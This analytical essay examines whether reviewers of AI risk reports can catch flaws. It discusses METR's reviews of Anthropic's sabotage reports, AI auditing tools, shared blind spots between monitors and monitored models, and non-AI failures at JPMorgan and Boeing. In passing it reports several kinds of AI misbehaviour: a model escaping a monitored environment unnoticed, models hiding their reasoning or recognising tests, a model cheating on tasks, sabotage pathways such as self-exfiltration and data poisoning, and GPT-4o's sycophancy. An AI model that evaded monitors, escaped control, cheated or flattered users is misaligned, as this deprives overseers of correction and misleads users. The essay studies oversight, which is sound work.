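The most encouraging result comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built eight statistical models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra examined each copy three times, using only a calculator that returned that copy's predictions, and typically took 16 minutes. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and nearly always listed it first.

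The AI also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but minor features of the model, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. The AI also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 attempts on the flawless models. A reviewer using it would spend less time finding faults and more time deciding which ones mattered. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report before a person reads it.

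Access to the weights made almost no difference here. For two of the models, the AI's description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions when the AI had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. This fits an earlier study by Liu and Yang, in which being able to calculate mattered more than seeing the weights. But these models had just 25 inputs, so a few thousand queries could map most of what they did. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, which is probably why the training data were so useful in Anthropic's game.

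### Critics for code and validators for banks

Companies can also use critic models, which read a program and point out errors. A critic could have flagged that the saboteur's repair left the safety monitor with no rules. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does.

A critic is valuable mainly because people cannot read everything. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 code changes each month, ten of which contain a serious fault. A critic that caught 80% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound changes would flag about 208 changes, eight of them correctly. Reviewers could read 208 changes but not 10,000. They would still need enough skill to pick out the eight faulty ones, and the critic would miss the other two.

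Some quants, the specialists who build and test financial models, doubt that AI can validate banks' models, while supervisors cautiously welcome the idea, according to Risk.net's *Bot's job?*. Liu and Yang's results partly support both sides. Predicting death from facts about a patient is statistically similar to predicting default from facts about a borrower, so an AI validator might well find a reversed risk factor in a credit model. But Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24, so a bank that knows which flaws it fears may not need an AI validator. They also told the AI which three kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show what an AI would find if nobody had named the flaw.

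Even a good AI validator would not provide effective challenge by itself, because effective challenge also requires independence and standing. Someone at the bank would have to decide which of the validator's reports were right and defend them to the developers.

### When the tool shares the system's blind spots

AI tools can share blind spots with the systems they check, just as expert reviewers can with developers. Statisticians call this correlated error. The risk is especially high when the tool and the system come from the same company and were trained on much of the same data. Treutlein and colleagues write that Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of new models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is typical.

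Suppose an AI tool misses ten of every 100 serious flaws. If it misses all ten by chance, a second run will, on average, miss only one of them again. But if five of the ten are flaws that this kind of model never detects, two runs will miss those five and, on average, about 0.3 of the others, and even ten runs will still miss the five.

Shared blind spots make a clean result less reassuring. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and the tool misses one flaw in ten but never raises a false alarm. One clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.1%. A second clean report lowers it to 0.1% if the misses are independent, but only to 0.6% if half of the misses are flaws that both checks would always miss. In the second case, a reviewer who treated the reports as independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about five.

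Liu and Yang's experiment produced this pattern. The AI missed one of the 24 flaws, and missed it in all three attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-24 chance of missing any given flaw, all three would miss that flaw about once in 14,000 times. The flaw was the smallest of its kind, so it was presumably harder to see in every attempt. The purpose-written program found it, which is a good reason to pair an AI tool with a different kind of check rather than run the same tool again.

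A company could also use an AI critic from another developer. This should remove some blind spots, but models from different companies learn from similar text, and it is unclear how much their mistakes overlap. An AI tool may also give false reports. In Anthropic's blind test, one of the two harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor.

### Developers who understand less of what they ship

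AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so developers may also understand less of what they release. A developer who approves an AI's change may know its purpose and that it passed the tests, but not how it works. If a reviewer asks why a training data filter has a particular setting, the developer may repeat an explanation they got from the AI a minute earlier. The expertise gap between them is then smaller only because the developer knows less, which doesn't improve the review.

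This weakens the case for reviewers who merely match the developers, since both may be relying on the same AI. It also affects safety cases, which assume that the developers know the system well enough to argue about it. Reviewers could test that assumption with little effort by picking 20 important changes at random and asking the person who approved each one to explain it without AI help. If the approvers could not explain six of them, executives would have evidence that the developers don't fully understand what they are releasing, which matters even if all 20 changes are sound.

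The models are also becoming harder to oversee. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's tests had since found many of these properties weakening, some faster than expected.

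凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. It also reports that in a simulated environment with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, against less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor in that test saw only the model's actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

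Less expert reviewers may lose the most if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Written reasoning is the evidence that takes the least skill to use, as the saboteur's remark about its hidden goal shows. With less of it to read, reviewers would have to infer more from actions or internal activity, which usually takes a specialist. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the company's models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it bases this on imperfect measures.

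Human reviewers can't keep up simply by reading more. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, one researcher said AI agents produce too much activity for humans to realistically monitor without more AI. Companies therefore have little choice about using AI tools in reviews, but they can decide how much those tools differ from the system under review.

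### Comparing access, skill and tools

None of these experiments compared expert auditors with less expert ones. AISI gave the same blue team different levels of access, and AuditBench gave the same AI agent different tools. To learn whether access and tools can replace expertise, researchers would have to vary all three on the same planted flaws.

As in the experiment with altered release reports, researchers could recruit expert builders and non-technical auditors. Half of each group could only query the system, while the other half would also have the records, the weights and a technician to run what they asked for. Within each group and level of access, half would work with an AI agent, making eight combinations. With 25 attempts per combination, the comparisons by expertise, access and AI help would each have the 100 attempts per side that such an experiment needs. To find out whether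 the AI agent helped the auditors more than the builders, the researchers would need about four times as many attempts for the same precision.

The time needed would depend on the flaws. AISI's blue team spent 32 person-hours per model in its first phase, and at that rate 200 attempts would take one person nearly four years. Anthropic's auditor spent 24 minutes per model, so 200 attempts would take it 80 hours. Researchers could start with obvious flaws and move on to concealed ones if the early results were promising.

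Some of the models should be harmless, because AISI's auditors did worst at recognising those. The researchers should not tell anyone what kinds of flaw to expect, and should record which flaws each person or tool missed, to measure how often they missed the same ones. If the auditors with full access and an AI agent found nearly as many flaws as the builders, a company could safely rely on fewer experts. If they did that well only when someone had described the flaw beforehand, the company would still need people who can think of new ways for a model to fail.

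## Do reviewers who depend on the developer still change its conclusions?

Reviewers who can think of new ways for a model to fail still depend on the developers for facts, and internal reviewers also depend on the company for their pay. The fullest public evidence on whether such reviewers can change a developer's mind comes from Anthropic, which has published several reports on the risks of its models since October 2025, along with reviews of those reports. The reviewers got Anthropic to rewrite parts of its arguments and sped up a change in how it trains models. But even when they found serious faults in the evidence, they usually agreed that the risk was low.

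### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic (2025) wrote its first risk report, on sabotage, as practice. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The model had not crossed the threshold at which the company's policy would require such a report, so no decision depended on the result.

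The report covers nine pathways from sabotage to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular safety projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data used to train that model. It could leak secrets to harm Anthropic, copy itself outside the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers, or distort decisions in major governments. Anthropic found leaks the hardest to rule out, though they were also the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

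Anthropic supported the conclusion with three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing complex tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The claim about hiding matters most to a reviewer, because a model that could hide its reasoning might also have distorted the evidence for the other two.

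Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review, which Anthropic published with the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had all the information the report's authors had. The team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

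In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that both the internal review team and METR, the outside evaluator, doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The two reviews led the authors to revise their account of the threats substantially. They did not accept every criticism, and thought that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They published the report anyway, which at least let readers see that the reviewers had not simply approved the final text.

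### What METR disputed

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and answers to its own questions. Its main objection was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and recognising a test may be a simple one. If the model could recognise tests without writing anything down, it might behave well whenever someone was testing it and leave no sign of why. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

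METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and without any, even existing models might have succeeded. A reviewer could ask where those judgments came from without knowing how to train a model. METR needed more expertise to object that a model's weakness against jailbreaks reveals almost nothing about how well it performs long tasks.

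An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Since some of those 12 were new, Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. It answered some objections by changing the report and others by giving METR more information, so an issue could have disappeared because METR had been wrong or had lacked a fact.

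The most useful correction began with a routine question on an assurance checklist that METR sent to Anthropic. The question was whether training had penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR requested details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. A model that loses reward for writing down harmful thoughts may learn to leave them out, so the finding weakened the case for trusting the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic revised the report.

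Anthropic said that "internal miscommunications" became clear only because of METR's questions. The company had already moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, and it credits METR with speeding up some of the changes.

This suggests that skill and access may not be enough. The stress-testing team had both, yet the mistake apparently went uncorrected until an outsider asked about it. Perhaps the internal reviewers had heard the same wrong account as the people who wrote the report and saw no reason to check it. METR needed to know that the question was important, but only someone who could find out what had happened in training could answer it.

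METR then tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This was a weak test, because one employee is unlikely to know about every part of training. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

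### The staff survey

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had planned to publish its sabotage report on the model shortly afterward. METR had not reviewed the report before the launch, so its findings could not have delayed the release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic did not have when it approved the release.

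METR disagreed with Anthropic on two main points about Opus 4.6. It thought the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and it found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence for such a limit was a survey of its own staff, in which none of 16 people believed the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

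The original answers were less reassuring. Three of the 16 had called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that a follow-up aimed at people who gave the worrying answer could also have pressured them. Even if none of the 16 had really believed the model could do the job, that result would still be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues believing it, assuming the 16 were a random sample.

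METR also brought its own evidence. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR had not used identical methods for both models. Still, an internal reviewer who relied on the company's tests might have missed this sign that something had got worse.

Anthropic's private answers only sometimes reassured METR. An automated search for training tasks that rewarded seeking power failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people check that this 4% looked no worse than the rest, which helped persuade METR to downgrade its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected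 errors in the company's other experiments.

METR shared its draft on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one more issue that private answers had already partly settled. On its website, METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the original version. This is sensible, because a review of only the corrected text makes the developers' first attempt look better than it was.

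### Agreement with a conclusion but not the argument

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support this claim.

The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak because the sample was small, the answer choices were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have corrected by checking the original responses.

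METR's other objection, which took more thought, was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. An auditor who checked every figure in the survey could have missed this, because the problem was in the survey's questions.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It also relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic proposed changes, but METR still found the argument inadequate in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

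METR agreed with the conclusion, but the company would need a better argument for its next model, which would not have months of public use to rely on. An executive who read only that METR agreed might not have realized this. Internal reviewers should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is right and whether the developers' evidence supports it.

### Two reviews of the August report

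Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised the company's rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to ai.rud.is. It kept the risk from automated research at low but sounded less sure of that rating, partly because models now scored too well on the company's best tests for the results to show the models' limits.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. A reviewer who has only the report can test its reasoning but has to trust its facts. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. If the company had not known about the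 gap, such a reviewer could not have discovered it, however skilled.

For the section on automated research, METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

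The public and private reports also gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

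The public statement may well have been true, but it left out the most important doubt. Any employee with both versions could have noticed the omission by reading carefully, without technical skill.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a much larger study on the same day as that review, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units companies use to charge for model use), mostly for analysing the data.

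METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

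The answer also depended on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thought the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress had doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI. METR still had to rely on judgment despite having more access, and it reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

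Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

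These rights solve part of the disclosure problem, since readers know that hidden evidence exists and that somebody outside the company has looked at it. But readers cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence well, which matters when experts who saw it were unsure what it meant. In 2025, by contrast, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions to its pilot report small and reasonable. By November 2026, outside reviewers had far more access, but the public could see a smaller share of the evidence those reviewers relied on.

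### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

The estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

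Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. After reading the public version, Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

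METR may have changed Anthropic's mind, but Anthropic might have made the same statement without METR. Anthropic must have seen the findings before 5 November, because it had redacted them, so they may have influenced the first filing as well as the second. But the company's central estimate was close to two in August, and in September its chief executive publicly called for a slowdown, with AI speeding up AI research as the leading concern. It would take dated internal drafts, or an account from someone involved, to show which explanation is right.

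If METR was right that the July models may already have crossed the threshold, Anthropic could have been almost four months late in recognising it. An internal reviewer might have shortened that delay by insisting in August on reporting both the central estimate and the chance that it was too low.

### Inside and outside reviewers

The stress-testing team and METR did similar work on the pilot report, but they depended on Anthropic in different ways:

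| | Stress-testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Close experience of Anthropic's own methods | Experience of testing several companies' models |
| Access | Everything the pilot report's authors had | Unredacted reports and answers to questions, and later employee-like access |
| Pay | Employed by Anthropic | No fee, but free access and tokens |
| Publication | Anthropic chose to publish its 2025 review | Anthropic could redact its reviews and veto some of them |
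| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in assessing the most capable models. It says they should also be independent, which means holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Even frank employees could hardly meet that standard.

METR also depends on developers to some extent. Anthropic can stop giving METR's staff access, though it can't cut their salaries. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other companies that have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. It could therefore cope with losing one company's goodwill more easily than an employee could with losing a job, but losing the goodwill of several would be a serious problem.

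METR's right to publish has varied from one project to the next. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests itself.

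Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of the Opus 4.6 report. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared. Anthropic required METR to reword its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants developers in such arrangements to be able to require only redactions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

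An internal team can raise an objection while developers are still choosing a test, whereas METR received the Opus 4.6 report after the model's release. But METR can publish a disagreement that employees might have to keep internal. The two can also help each other. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the internal critiques in both 2025 and 2026, so the outside reviewers could start from problems the internal ones had already found.

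### Who reads the unredacted report

Other employees may know things that neither group of reviewers knows. Anthropic made the redacted parts of its pilot report available to its technical staff, and its policy now requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. In 2025, METR asked the company to let staff read its answers to the assurance checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

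Whether employees catch an error in the report depends partly on who sees it. Suppose five employees know that a statement about training is wrong, and the company shows the report to a tenth of its staff, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the five is shown it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Choosing readers from the teams that did the work would raise the chance considerably, as would showing everyone a version with only a few secrets removed. The employees who know about the error must also read the relevant page and feel safe enough to speak up.

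Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which could matter a good deal if the company's relations with an evaluator became strained. METR first reviewed the company's reports at the company's invitation, and executives who dislike a review can look for a gentler reviewer next time. That would be harder if the trust used its power, although the company would still control much of what the reviewers saw.

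### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic invites critics and publishes their objections, so it is probably more willing than most companies to act on them. Its record shows that reviewers who depend on a developer can correct the developer's arguments, but not how often this happens at companies that keep their reviews private.

We also can't tell from the record whether these reviewers could have overturned a dangerously wrong conclusion. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and in its November 2026 review of automated research. If Anthropic was right each time, a reviewer would have agreed whether or not it was willing to challenge Anthropic. METR made a similar point in 2025 when it criticised Anthropic's tests with deliberately flawed models, saying that catching broad, obvious misbehaviour is little evidence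 of being able to catch subtle misbehaviour. Anthropic has since tested its release audits on models trained to sabotage it, but their sabotage was also overt.

The closest comparison is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine private evidence about controls on AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI, compared with 16 people in Anthropic's survey.

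That study shows that at least three other developers are willing to give outsiders access. It provides much less evidence about their internal reviewers, because it did not compare a developer's own risk report with an internal critique and the changes that followed. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case has the same limitation. Other developers could publish how many serious objections their internal reviewers raised before each release, how many led to a change, and how many the company overruled. This would provide better evidence without revealing many secrets.

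## When reviews failed, was knowledge or authority missing?

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's reviewers have never had to overturn a conclusion that would have led to disaster. Reviewers at JPMorgan, OpenAI and Boeing have faced decisions that went badly wrong, and investigators or the companies later explained how. More expert reviewers with the same powers should have been able to stop the mistake if knowledge was missing, or the same reviewers with a veto if authority was.

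### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan, a US bank, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office managed $350 billion, almost twice the bank's equity. Yet senior managers had scrutinised its risk management less than that of the businesses that served clients, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019), a case study that draws on the findings of the bank's task force.

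The office had just adopted a new model of value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. According to CFO magazine, the task force found that the person who built the model lacked experience and had asked for support. The bank did limited validation, and a risk committee approved the model.

Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, argues that the reviewers asked whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it. The office wanted to change the measure used to check whether it stayed within its limits, and the new measure made its positions look safer.

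According to the site, the task force also found that a spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the model's estimate of how much prices moved was half what it should have been. For instance, a change from 100 to 110 is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. A US Senate report supports the factor of two. Investigators and others disagreed about whether the error was an accident.

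Reviewers could have found the error without being able to design a risk model. They could have redone a few calculations by hand, or compared the model's figures with the portfolio's past results. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and VaR is set at the 95% level, losses should exceed it on 5% of days. If the VaR figure is half what it should be, losses exceed it on about 20% of days. Over 60 trading days, the reviewers would have seen about 12 such losses instead of the expected three.

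But the people who might have insisted on these checks were poorly placed to do so. According to CFO, the office's risk committee seldom met, and the office's chief risk officer, who had started only in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions that failed. The bank's overall chief risk officer had also started that January and did not have time to make sure the office's risk staff were working as they should. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

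According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, the bank replaced the senior managers responsible and took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. The board also halved the chief executive's pay for 2012. A board committee recommended that directors make clear what they expected of risk staff's capabilities, stature and independence, which is very close to the bank regulators' idea of effective challenge. It also wanted directors to hear more about important model approvals, have a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer, and add risk experts to internal audit. The board therefore tried to supply both knowledge and authority.

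The bank's managers wrote the task force report, relying heavily on the traders' recollections, some of which they could not verify. The board's committee did its own interviews and agreed with the substance of the report. JPMorgan still warned that regulators might see the facts differently.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed its review.

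The developers had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The developers did not know this before the launch, so they were not withholding it from the reviewers.

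OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four main ways. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Failing the safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Finally, experienced model designers spent a long time talking to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

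Some of these designers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly identified sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding the update, and it chose to launch.

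OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong decision. The favourable user tests were weak evidence because people often like being flattered. To use invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 20% chance that the update was too sycophantic. If users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of others, a favourable test should raise that chance to 27%. If expert testers feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and a tenth of others, their unease should then raise it to 65%. A good score can therefore be a reason to take an uneasy tester more seriously.

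OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and user tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions. These changes would give testers more authority and better evidence. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or who would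 decide whether their concerns were serious enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The 737 MAX included MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the first version on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the rest.

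The House Transportation Committee's final report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff prepared the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

One of Boeing's faulty assumptions was that pilots would deal with an MCAS malfunction even if they were not familiar with the software. But Boeing also withheld crucial information about MCAS from pilots, airlines and the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. A reviewer who knew both facts could have seen the problem without an engineering degree.

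Such a reviewer could have asked Boeing to put pilots who had never heard of MCAS in a simulator and trigger an MCAS malfunction. If one pilot in ten could not recover, a test with 30 pilots would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one who couldn't.

Some people at Boeing raised concerns about the safety of MCAS, but the company dismissed their concerns or did not deal with them adequately (AirInsight, 2020). Other Boeing employees carried out certification tasks for the FAA. Much like internal reviewers at an AI laboratory, they were paid by the company but were supposed to look after somebody else's interests. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the investigators' five main factors, along with production pressure and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

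The FAA's own specialists had more independence, but their managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). This general finding does not establish that any of the specialists had objected to MCAS, and they could hardly have objected to features they had not heard about.

### What each review lacked

The table scores each case from 0 to 2. A 0 means the published accounts give little sign that something was missing, a 1 means its absence probably contributed to the failure, and a 2 means its absence was probably a main cause.

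| Case | Skill | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 1: the modeller lacked experience, though the error took little skill to find | 0: the bank had the spreadsheet and the past results | 2: both chief risk officers were new, and the committee rarely met | 1: some risk managers did not feel able to challenge the office |
| GPT-4o | 1: testers sensed a problem but did not identify it | 1: no release test measured sycophancy | 0: OpenAI does not mention a shortage of time | 2: the testers' unease counted for less than favourable metrics |
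| 737 MAX | 0: the FAA had technical experts | 2: Boeing withheld crucial facts about MCAS | 1: Boeing was under pressure to keep to its schedule | 2: Boeing dismissed internal concerns, and FAA managers overruled experts |

These scores are judgments, and others could reasonably change several. JPMorgan's score for time is the most debatable, because a hurried reviewer and a careless one would miss the same formula. The zeros are also uncertain. OpenAI's testers may well have been short of time even though the company does not mention it, and some MCAS reviewers may have lacked skills that the investigators had no reason to discuss.

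No case scores 2 for skill, which seems to count against the view that reviewers must match the developers' expertise. At JPMorgan, matching the developer's expertise would not have helped much, because the developer was inexperienced too. But we can't tell from the scores which remedy would have worked, because a highly skilled reviewer can sometimes make up for missing information, and one with authority can demand more time.

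### More expertise or a veto

A veto would not have stopped JPMorgan from adopting the faulty model, because nobody had found the error. The committee that approved the model could presumably have rejected it. A more expert reviewer would have been more likely to find the error, but so would a less expert one who was given an afternoon and told to redo the calculations. As with the classifiers that did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the problem was that nobody carried out a simple test.

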